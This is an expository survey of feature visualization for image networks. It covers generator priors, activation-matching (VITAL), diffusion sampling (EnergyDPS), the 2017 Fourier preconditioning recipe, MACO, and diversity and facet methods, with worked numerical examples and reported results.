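
A picture's realism may come from the generator. Görgün and colleagues regard this as the key drawback of generative priors, because it is unclear which parts of a picture reflect the network under study.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* includes several controls to check that the pictures reflect what the units have learned and not just the generator. In the most direct one, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, the 1,000 ImageNet classes and an altered copy of every class. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their color channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then produced pictures for all the class units. Units for normal classes gave whole, sharp objects in natural colors, and units for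 altered classes gave cut-up, miscolored or blurry ones. Because each classifier contained both kinds of unit and the generator never changed, the difference must come from what the units had learned.

A second control examined classes whose generated images showed no complete object, such as a dog class that produced only patches of fur. For five of these classes, Nguyen and colleagues moved the training photographs that showed a standard view of the whole object into separate classes and trained a new network. The images generated for the new classes showed whole school buses and standing terriers. Such views had made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 4% of the terrier photographs, compared with 31% for "table lamp", which had always come out whole. The structure was therefore missing because of the training data, and the generator had not filled it in.

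They also tested networks that had memorized small training sets. The networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet had validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%. Their pictures were recognizable but worse than those from a network with 57.4% accuracy.

These controls show that the generator does not make everything look like a good photograph, but none of them separates an object from its usual surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the optimized picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers tend to stand on grass, so it may add grass to any mower, whether or not the unit responds to it. A simple check would be to remove the grass from the finished picture and measure the activation again.

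The controls also cannot reveal what the generator leaves out, such as the faint, informative patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximizes an activation. It uses no generator. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

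The method sorts the activations within each channel before comparing them with the reference images. Suppose a channel detects beaks at four positions, and two reference photographs of birds give the activations 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0, 6, 0, 0. Sorted and averaged, they give a target of 0, 0, 0, 7. An image with a single beak of strength 7 has a mean squared error of 0 wherever the beak is. An image with a beak at every position, with activations 9, 9, 9, 9, has an error of 61.75, although plain activation maximization would score it higher.

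Hidden units need one more step because their reference patches also share irrelevant content. For example, many reference patches for a unit that detects beaks will also contain grass. Before comparing the distributions, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response.

Görgün and colleagues tested class images from five networks against three baselines. One was the search over spatial frequencies from *Feature Visualization*. MACO, a later variant, fixes the strength of each frequency at that of a typical photograph and optimizes only the phases. DeepInversion also uses statistics of real features. The results for a 50-layer ResNet were:

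| Method | Correctly classified by the ResNet | Distance from real photographs (lower is closer) | Correctly classified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency search | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The CLIP column is the most informative because CLIP was not used to make the images. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher than the baselines' for how well they matched a class name and how well they matched the patches that activate a hidden unit. When participants described class images in their own words, their descriptions were closer to the true class for VITAL's images than for the baselines'.

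The pictures are much more readable, but some of what they show comes from the reference photographs. If most photographs of dumbbells contain arms, matching their activations will tend to produce arms even if the class score ignores them. Relevance scores should reduce this problem to the extent that they are accurate. VITAL's advantage over a generator is that all the information from the photographs passes through the network under study, so the picture can contain only what that network registers. This still does not show which of those features the chosen unit responds to.

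### Sampling with a diffusion model

The newest work returns to the probabilistic reading with a much stronger image model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how natural images would have to change for a unit to become more active on average. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$ while reaching a mean activation of at least $m$:

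$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[a(x)] \ge m$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over images drawn from $q$, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where a higher target $m$ requires a larger $\beta$. Taking the logarithm gives $\log p(x) + \beta a(x)$ plus a constant. This is the sum from *Plug & Play Generative Networks* with an activation in place of the class's log-probability, so it applies to any unit.

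A small example shows how it differs from picking the strongest images. Suppose there are three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share of natural images | Share with a cutoff at 1 | Share under $q$, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 2 | 9% | 90% | 22% |
| C | 5 | 1% | 10% | 49% |

Maximization returns only C. A cutoff of 1 returns mostly B, which barely passes it. Raising the cutoff to 3 would replace B entirely with C. The shares under $q$ change smoothly with $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues prove that $q$ is never further from natural images than the result of a cutoff with the same mean activation.

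They draw images from $q$ with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the model predicts the finished image. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, computes the activation for that prediction and shifts the current noisy image along the gradient, with a strength proportional to $\beta$.

EnergyDPS was tested on features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had extracted from one layer of DINOv3, a recent image model. The test compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator until the output activates the target. All three methods were tuned to similar activations, between 15.3 and 16.5, on 100 random features. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer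 nearly tied, at 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49.

Four people and two AI models then judged how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced the set. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Both AI models also ranked EnergyDPS first.

The quality scores are weak evidence about the features, because a diffusion model produces natural-looking images whatever guides it. The ratings are more relevant, but they came from only four people, and a clear concept can still be the wrong one. Because the activations were matched, no method could have won by ignoring the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favor plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that are important to the model. Their sampler is also slower than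 optimization and needs more memory.

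## Changing the coordinates of the search: the 2017 method

A learned prior makes pictures readable by adding knowledge of photographs, so it is unclear how much of a picture comes from the network. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert got readable pictures without an image model. They attribute much of the difficulty to how the search changes the image. Gradient ascent on pixel values is only one way to increase an activation, and it tends to change static quickly and smooth shapes slowly. Standard optimization tools can reverse this without altering the network or the quantity being maximized.

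### Filtering the gradient

The idea came from blurring. Blurring the image removes fine detail at every step, even detail that the gradient keeps adding back, while blurring the gradient weakens fine detail only in the newest change.

Suppose the gradient adds 1 to the strength of a four-pixel wave at every step, and the blur removes 71% of whatever it acts on. If the blur acts on the image, the wave levels off at a strength of about 0.4. If it acts on the gradient, the wave grows by 0.29 per step and reaches 29 after 100 steps, so fine detail can still appear, though slowly.

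*Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015, but code that Øygard released blurs the image instead. Each step in *deepdraw mixing classes*, a notebook that combines two classes in one picture, adds the gradient to the image and then blurs the result. *Peeking inside Convnets* describes the same order. The notebook's blur narrows from 2.5 pixels to 0.78 over the first 190 steps and to about 0.3 by the end, so fine detail can still build up late in the search.

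Mordvintsev worked on the gradient itself in the 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which the GitHub user izgzhen reposted in 2018. The notebook's argument is about speed. A smoothness prior suppresses high frequencies a little at every step so that low frequencies can catch up, and this takes many steps. Mordvintsev proposed strengthening the low frequencies of the gradient directly, with a Laplacian pyramid, which separates an image into bands of coarser and coarser detail:

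1. Blur the gradient slightly and keep every second pixel, which gives a half-size copy without the finest detail.
2. Enlarge the copy and subtract it from the original. The difference is the finest band.
3. Repeat this on the half-size copy until there are four bands and a small, coarse remainder.
4. Divide each band and the remainder by its own average strength, then add them all back together.

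If the static in a gradient has a strength of 5 and the coarse remainder a strength of 0.1, the static would normally change the image 50 times as fast. After normalization, both have a strength of 1. The notebook produced smooth pictures of single GoogLeNet channels with only ten steps at each of three image sizes. However, normalization discards information about how strongly the network responds to each band, so a band with a negligible gradient influences the image as much as any other.

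A simpler obstacle was that a search cannot start from a unit that a ReLU has switched off. Mordvintsev got around this by maximizing the value before the ReLU, and Øygard by replacing the network's ReLUs with leaky ones, which keep a small slope below zero.

### Preconditioning

Mordvintsev had found that normalizing the gradient's frequencies radically changed the pictures. Olah recognized this as a form of preconditioning, which rescales the directions of a search so that it moves faster along some than others, without changing the objective. Preconditioning is equivalent to ordinary gradient ascent in different coordinates.

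To see why, write the image as $x = Az$, where $z$ holds the new coordinates and $A$ is a fixed, invertible matrix. Let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $A^{\mathsf T} g$. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes $z$ by $\epsilon A^{\mathsf T} g$, so the image changes by

$$\Delta x = A\,\Delta z = \epsilon\, A A^{\mathsf T} g$$

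If $A$ is the identity matrix, this is the usual search over pixels.

Now take an image made of two waves, with 1 and 100 cycles across its width, and scale each coordinate by 1/frequency:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/10{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradient is 1 for the coarse wave and 50 for the fine one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the usual search adds 0.1 to the coarse wave and 5 to the fine one. The search in the new coordinates adds 0.1 and 0.0005. The factor of 1/100 applies twice, once when the chain rule converts the gradient to the new coordinates and again when $A$ converts the step back into an image.

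The published method uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. This roughly cancels one of the two factors, so the fine wave moves about 1/100 as fast as the coarse one, however large its gradient.

An invertible $A$ can produce any image, so scaling by 1/frequency still allows even pure static. A generator also changes coordinates, from a code to an image, but it can produce only some images.

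The choice of pixel coordinates also affects the search, because the direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured. Olah and colleagues compare three measures. Adding up squared pixel changes gives the usual gradient. Limiting the largest change to any pixel gives a step in which every pixel moves by the same amount, like the sign step that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make adversarial examples. This step increases high frequencies, while measuring distance in suitably rescaled coordinates reduces them. All three directions raise the activation. A search over raw pixels therefore assumes that a change in static counts as much as an equally large change in a smooth shape.

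### Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colors

For a first guess at $A$, Olah and colleagues recommend coordinates in which photographs are decorrelated and whitened. The numbers that describe a photograph should have no linear relation to one another and should all vary by the same amount. Pixels fail the first condition. *Spatial regularities*, a chapter of a draft textbook, explains that knowing the light at one point of a natural image makes it possible to predict the light nearby.

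Two neighboring pixels are enough to show the remedy. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. In an image two pixels wide, the sum is the lowest frequency and the difference the highest. For a larger image, the Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves, also gives uncorrelated coordinates if the correlation between a pixel and its neighbor is the same everywhere. Photographs meet this condition only approximately because skies, for example, are usually at the top.

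Whitening then scales each wave by its typical strength in photographs. According to *Spatial regularities*, this strength falls off as 1/frequency. The two-wave example uses this scaling, which is also the default in Lucent, a later version of the 2017 code for the PyTorch framework.

With whitened coordinates, $AA^{\mathsf T}$ equals $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the photographs, and a step becomes

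$$\Delta x = \epsilon\,\Sigma\, g$$

For the two pixels, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (1.9, 1.9), and a gradient of (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −0.1). The search therefore brightens both pixels together 19 times as fast as it brightens one and darkens the other.

The formula also connects preconditioning to one explanation of the noise. In the simplified example from Ilyas and colleagues, the best classifier weights an image by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which amplifies a faint but reliable pattern. Multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma$ cancels this amplification exactly, because $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \mu$. The gradient was 1 for the coarse pattern and 10 for the fine one, and it becomes 1 and 0.1, the average strengths of the two patterns in the class. In this ideal case, preconditioning keeps the informative fine pattern at its natural strength relative to the coarse one. A deep network isn't linear,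 and it has other sources of static, such as strides, which the same multiplication weakens but doesn't cancel.

The Fourier transform leaves red, green and blue correlated with one another. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a covariance matrix $C$ as $LL^{\mathsf T}$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. The search changes a vector $c$, and the color of a pixel is $Lc$. For two color channels with the same variances and correlation as the two pixels,

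$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first coordinate by 1 raises red by 1 and green by 0.9. Raising the second by 1 adds 0.44 to green and doesn't change red. A plain gradient step again depends only on $LL^{\mathsf T}$, so the search changes the two channels together 19 times as fast as it separates them. Wei and colleagues had found that the network does little to prevent garish colors, but in these coordinates such colors form slowly.

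Lucent finally applies a sigmoid, which keeps every color value between 0 and 1 and replaces a limit on the image's norm.

### The full recipe

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam, with a step size of 0.05, in the decorrelated coordinates. At each step, the program first alters the image as follows:

1. It adds a border of 16 pixels, which keeps artifacts at the edge out of the picture.
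2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. It rescales the image by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. It rotates the image by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops off the border.

Like the jitter in DeepDream, the two shifts counter static that depends on the network's grid. The method uses no penalty on the image and no model trained on photographs. It uses only two properties of photographs, the correlations between their colors and the decline in strength at higher frequencies.

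Olah and colleagues published their code as a library called Lucid. In March 2018, Google promoted it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, together with notebooks that run in a web browser. Lucid keeps the objective, the coordinates and the transformations separate, so a researcher can change one without changing the others.

One of the Lucid notebooks reproduces the article's comparisons between methods on a single channel of layer 4b. The examples with no regularization and with frequency penalties search over plain pixels. The example with random transformations uses the default coordinates, which are Fourier with decorrelated colors. Its cleaner picture therefore reflects both the transformations and the change of coordinates, not the transformations alone.

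### A catalog of GoogLeNet channels

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel in nine of GoogLeNet's layers, from 3a to 5b. Google's announcement of the paper summarized the progression through the layers as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Channels in 3a and 3b produce small textures that tile the image. Layer 4a, which follows a pooling step, has channels for dogs' eyes and bookshelves, and 4b has one for billiard balls. Layer 4c, where the appendix recommends starting, has channels for palm trees, houses and many kinds of wheel, and some of its units respond only to dogs on leashes.

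In higher layers, the pictures become harder to summarize. Some channels in 4d respond to several unrelated things. One channel in 4e responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike, while another responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. Channels in 5a still have fairly specific subjects, such as candles or traffic lights, but the appendix describes the pictures for 5b as "mostly nonsensical collages".

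The appendix suggests that single channels in 5b no longer correspond to meaningful ideas. Another possible explanation is that the method is failing, since the gradient for 5b passes through more layers than for any other layer in the catalog. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Øygard similarly reported that pictures from VGG-16 were much harder to interpret than those from the shallower VGG-S. The catalog's pictures alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

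Even so, the catalog is better evidence than a handful of chosen examples. It includes failures as well as successes, and it uses the same procedure and settings for every channel, so differences between channels cannot come from tuning.

### The scale from weak to strong regularization

Olah and colleagues also arranged the earlier methods by how strongly they restrict the image:

| Position on the scale | Methods |
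|---|---|
| No regularization | The 2009 search with only a size limit; adversarial examples |
| Frequency penalties | Total variation, blurs, the bilateral filter |
| Robustness to transformations | Jitter, small rotations and changes of scale |
| Learned priors | Patch databases, generators, denoising autoencoders |
| Dataset examples | Real photographs that activate the unit |

Pictures made with a weak prior contain no misleading correlations from photographs, but they may have little to do with how the network behaves in use. A strong prior makes the pictures realistic, but they may then include things that merely accompany whatever activates the unit. If the prior is learned and strong enough, the search is close to looking through a collection of photographs.

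The order is only rough. A heavy blur can distort a picture more than a mild learned prior does, and several methods combine families, as the 2015 and 2016 work with blurs and jitter did. Preconditioning has no obvious place on the scale. It reduces static in practice, but it doesn't rule out any image or add a penalty, and Olah and colleagues were not sure that it counts as regularization.

### Whether the search ends somewhere else

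The doubt is whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Preconditioning does not move the activation's peaks, so if there is only one, a search that runs long enough will reach it in any coordinates. If there are several, the choice of coordinates can affect which one the search reaches.

Let $u$ be the strength of a coarse wave and $v$ the strength of a fine one, both limited to the range from 0 to 1, and let a unit have the activation

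$$a = u + 2v - 4uv$$

The unit responds to either wave alone but not to both together. Its activation is 1 at the coarse peak ($u = 1$, $v = 0$) and 2 at the fine peak ($u = 0$, $v = 1$). Starting from a blank image with a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent reaches the fine peak in six steps. With the 1/frequency scaling for waves of 1 and 100 cycles, the coarse wave grows by about 0.1 per step while the fine one barely changes. Once $u$ passes 0.5, the gradient reduces $v$ again, and the search ends at the coarse peak, with half the activation of the fine peak.

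Olah and colleagues report two observations that bear on whether preconditioning only speeds up optimization in deep networks or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it would eventually produce a good image without preconditioning. But with every other regularizer turned off, the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it is itself a regularizer.

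The second observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Every search stops after a limited number of steps, so a preconditioner that only slowed the growth of the static would also produce a cleaner picture. Olah and colleagues add that differences in settings make fair comparisons hard.

The Lucid tutorial prints the score that each search reaches after 512 steps, which provides a little more evidence:

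| Channel of layer 4a | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| 476 | Border, two shifts, strong rescaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| 2 | Pixel coordinates | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colors | 1,191 |

Transformations lower the score, as expected, because they restrict the image. Changing the coordinates raises it by 47%. This is consistent with preconditioning helping the search make progress, although a jump to a higher peak would also raise the score. Each figure comes from a single run.

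A better test would be to take a finished image from the preconditioned search and continue optimizing it in pixel coordinates, with no regularizer. If static returned and the activation rose, the image was not at a peak, and preconditioning had only delayed the static. If the image hardly changed, preconditioning had led the search to a different peak.

### Deeper networks and MACO

Results from later networks gave some support to the idea of a delay. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) reported that the 2017 method fails on a modern ResNet and on vision transformers, however many transformations they added. They used it to make ten pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the pictures. The pictures had far more energy in the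 high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

They suggested that the boost for low frequencies stops working in very deep models, so the high frequencies eventually come through. This is possible because the method slows static but doesn't prevent it. Depth may not be the only reason, however, because a vision transformer also has different kinds of layers from VGG.

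Their reply, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), turns the slowdown into a prohibition. Each wave in an image has a magnitude $r$, its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

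Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The search can shift a fine wave sideways to sharpen an outline, but it can't make the wave stronger than it is in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues chose this division because people recognize objects mainly by phase. It also halves the number of values to optimize and leaves no penalty to tune. They used 256 steps and only two transformations: adding noise and taking random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

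Like the 2009 method, MACO fixes the norm of the image, because the norm depends only on the magnitudes of the image's waves and MACO fixes all of them. Erhan and colleagues constrained only the norm of the whole image, whereas MACO fixes the magnitude at each frequency, so the search cannot add static by strengthening the waves that produce it.

MACO fixes the magnitude of every spatial frequency in the image, so the search cannot leave a background blank. It can hide unimportant areas with a transparency mask. To make the mask, MACO averages the pixel gradients from every step and fades the regions where they were small.

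Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method and with a search over pixels, using 500 class pictures per network. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that can work with patches of different sizes. The first three rows show the distance between the pictures and photographs of the class, measured inside the network. The last two show the share of pictures that six other classifiers assigned to the right class, as a range from the lowest of the six to the highest.

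| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, pixel search | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| Distance, 2017 method | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Distance, MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Recognized, 2017 method | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |
| Recognized, MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |

On these networks, the 2017 coordinates were only slightly better than pixels, while MACO was much better. The distances favor MACO partly because its pictures are designed to have the frequency content of an average ImageNet photograph. The recognition rates are better evidence, since static that strongly activates one network should be less recognizable to six others. MACO's advantage was smaller in a later comparison by Görgün and colleagues on a 50-layer ResNet.

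Much of MACO's benefit also seems to come from the random crops. Fel and colleagues removed its parts one at a time on FlexiViT and measured how far the statistics of the generated pictures were from those of real photographs. Removing the crops raised this distance from 208 to 299. Also removing the noise raised it to 325, slightly worse than the 313 for the 2017 coordinates without any transformations. The logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7 with the same removals, so the more natural pictures activated their classes less.

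Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict a network's behavior. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a gray square over a different part, and guessed which would activate a class output more. Some had MACO pictures for the class, some had pictures from the 2017 method, and some had none. Among 174 people, the odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO as with no pictures. The 2017 pictures gave no significant benefit, and the transparency mask made no significant difference.

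This is good evidence that MACO's class pictures convey something useful. The analysis estimated a single effect for VGG16, a ResNet and a vision transformer together, so it does not show that MACO's advantage grows with depth. No group saw real photographs of the class, which might have helped as much.

Fixing the magnitudes can also constrain the image too much. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal some of what a model relies on, including misleading cues. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that exaggerates what a feature responds to in a photograph. In tests on GoogLeNet, Fourier coordinates and MACO both produced visible, meaningful changes, but MACO's results were slightly noisier and had less contrast when the magnitudes were fixed at those of the starting photograph. The paper concludes that MACO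 is over-constrained for this task.

### The recipe in recent work

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still attributes the limited adoption of feature visualization to its reliance on tricks and its trouble with deeper networks. But researchers continue to use all or part of the 2017 method on convolutional networks.

*SALVE* keeps the 2017 method's transformations, including the 16-pixel border, but searches over pixels with the older penalties instead of using the method's coordinates. Its target is a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in an 18-layer ResNet. For a "golf ball" feature, circles emerged from the noise first, then the ball's dimpled texture.

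*Probing the Probes* follows the 2017 method more closely, using the default transformations of a public implementation. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke used it to examine concept vectors in a 50-layer ResNet. A concept vector is a weighted combination of a layer's activations that a simple classifier learns to detect a concept. The picture for the "car" vector contained road and vegetation, so the vector seemed to respond to the surroundings of cars as well as to cars.

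They checked this by training a second classifier on images that the first had mistaken for cars, with no pictures of actual cars. The picture generated from the second classifier showed similar surroundings. When they removed the part of the first classifier's vector that it shared with the second's, the road and plants became much less prominent. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained on such mistakes still detected the intended concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers.

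The weak prior is an advantage here, because the 2017 recipe has no knowledge of roads to add.

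## Whether an optimized image describes a unit better than photographs do

An investigator can also find out what a unit detects by looking at the photographs that activate it most. These photographs are realistic, but they also show whatever usually surrounds the thing the unit detects. For example, the photographs that most activated the "car" vector in *Probing the Probes* would probably have shown roads even if the vector ignored them, because most cars are on roads.

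### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* argues for optimization mainly on the grounds that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Suppose a unit's activation is $3e$, where $e$ is the strength of a dog's eye in the image, and the rest of the face has no effect. Photographs rarely show a dog's eye without the face around it, so the nine that activate the unit most would probably all show faces, and a person would reasonably conclude that the unit detects dogs' faces. Optimization follows the gradient, which is 3 for the eye and 0 for the rest of the face, so it draws only eyes.

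An optimized image describes a unit better than photographs do only if the search adds nothing except what raises the activation, and practical methods don't quite meet that condition. If a unit responds to eyes, a generator trained on photographs may draw a face around the eye. With a weak prior, the search can find patterns that raise the activation but hardly ever occur in photographs, such as strong static, and these don't explain why a unit responds to a photograph of a dog.

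Optimization is also more flexible. An investigator can ask how an image that activates one unit would have to change to activate a second unit too, even if the collection has no suitable photograph.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that photographs offer more variety and a wider range of activations than optimized images do. An investigator can sort photographs by activation and look at weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones, whereas optimization usually gives one extreme image, or two if the investigator also searches for the lowest activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, warn that optimized images may miss features that produce, say, only 70% of the maximum activation. If a unit's activation reaches 10 for wheels and 7 for clock faces, a successful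 search produces an image of wheels, even if clocks are far more common in the photographs the network receives.

### Facets of a unit

A unit can also respond about equally to inputs that look very different. In their 2016 work on multifaceted visualization, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a "grocery store" output, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront. They suspected that a single search mixes different kinds of input in one image, with one part developing toward a red pepper and another toward a green one. This would explain some of the unnatural colors and disconnected fragments in earlier pictures.

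Wei and colleagues tried to separate facets in 2015, in the same work as their patch database. According to *Feature Visualization*, they recorded activations over the training set, grouped them into clusters and optimized an image for the center of each cluster. Nguyen and colleagues describe the technique as masking part of the gradient's path back through the network, and say it showed only two facets per class output. The two accounts may describe different steps of one procedure.

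Nguyen and colleagues' own method changes only the image from which the search begins. For a class output in CaffeNet, it works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record each one's code, the 4,096 activations in the second fully connected layer.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which the codes vary most, and then place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that puts similar codes close together.
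3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its center and start activation maximization from this blurry average.

Images optimized for the "bell pepper" output showed a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the building's facade by day and by night. Those for "bow tie" showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats. For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images, or patches of them, that activated each unit most. They found several facets at every level of the network, and more in the higher layers.

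The method is good at finding variety, but most of the variety comes from the photographs. A facet missing from the collection has no cluster, and the investigator chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures do not mean that the unit has ten facets. The average image also supplies colors and a rough layout, which the search may leave in place. Some of the finished "grocery store" pictures scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues point out that real photographs of the class often contain a lot of fruit, but the result also suggests that the starting image and the priors strongly limited which images the search could reach. *Feature Visualization* describes the approach as having only limited success.

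### The diversity term

Olah and colleagues looked for facets without clustering photographs. They optimize several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards the images for being different. To compare images, they borrow a description of texture from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, they compute the Gram matrix $G$ of a layer:

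$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} A_{x,y,i}\, A_{x,y,j}$$

where $A_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x, y)$. An entry is large if both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n \ne m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_m)\| \, \|\mathrm{vec}(G_n)\|}$$

where $m$ and $n$ run over the images and vec writes a matrix out as a single list. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The search maximizes $C$ together with the activations.

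A layer with two channels and two positions shows which differences count:

| Image | Channel 1 at the two positions | Channel 2 at the two positions | $G$ as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 0, 0, 4 |
| Q | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 4 |
| R | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

P and Q contain the same patterns in swapped positions, and their cosine similarity is 1. In R, the two patterns coincide, and its cosine similarity with P is 0.71. Moving a pattern elsewhere in the image therefore doesn't help the search, which has to produce a different texture.

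For one channel of GoogLeNet's layer 4a, the ordinary optimized image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

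This example supports both sides. The single optimized image was misleading, even though optimization is supposed to isolate causes, and checking the revised description required the photographs. But without the optimized images, it might have been hard to tell from the photographs what a spoon and a dog have in common.

For a channel in layer 5a, the diversity term produced several types of ball. Ideally, one picture would show a soccer ball and another a golf ball, but the term only requires the pictures to differ, so it may divide them in unnatural ways. It can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, because an extra detail makes one picture less like the others. An eye that appears in only one of the diverse images is therefore weak evidence that the channel responds to eyes, and an image that activates the channel strongly without any eyes shows that the channel doesn't need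 them.

*Feature Visualization* suggests that methods based on photographs may separate facets more naturally but help less in predicting how a network will behave on different data.

### Units with mixed meanings

The fur and ball channels each respond to a fairly coherent subject, but a channel in layer 4e responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. No single phrase covers all three. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong things to visualize.

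The search can also target a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, instead of a single unit. If $h$ is the list of the layer's activations and $v$ is a list of weights, the search maximizes $v \cdot h$. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Other combinations can be meaningful too. When Olah and colleagues maximized the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit, they obtained an image of a black-and-white mosaic.

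Szegedy and colleagues had raised the question in 2013, in the paper that also described adversarial examples. They compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images that scored highest along random directions, which are mixtures of units, and found that the two sets seemed equally meaningful. If so, a picture of a single unit would be no more informative than a picture of an arbitrary mixture.

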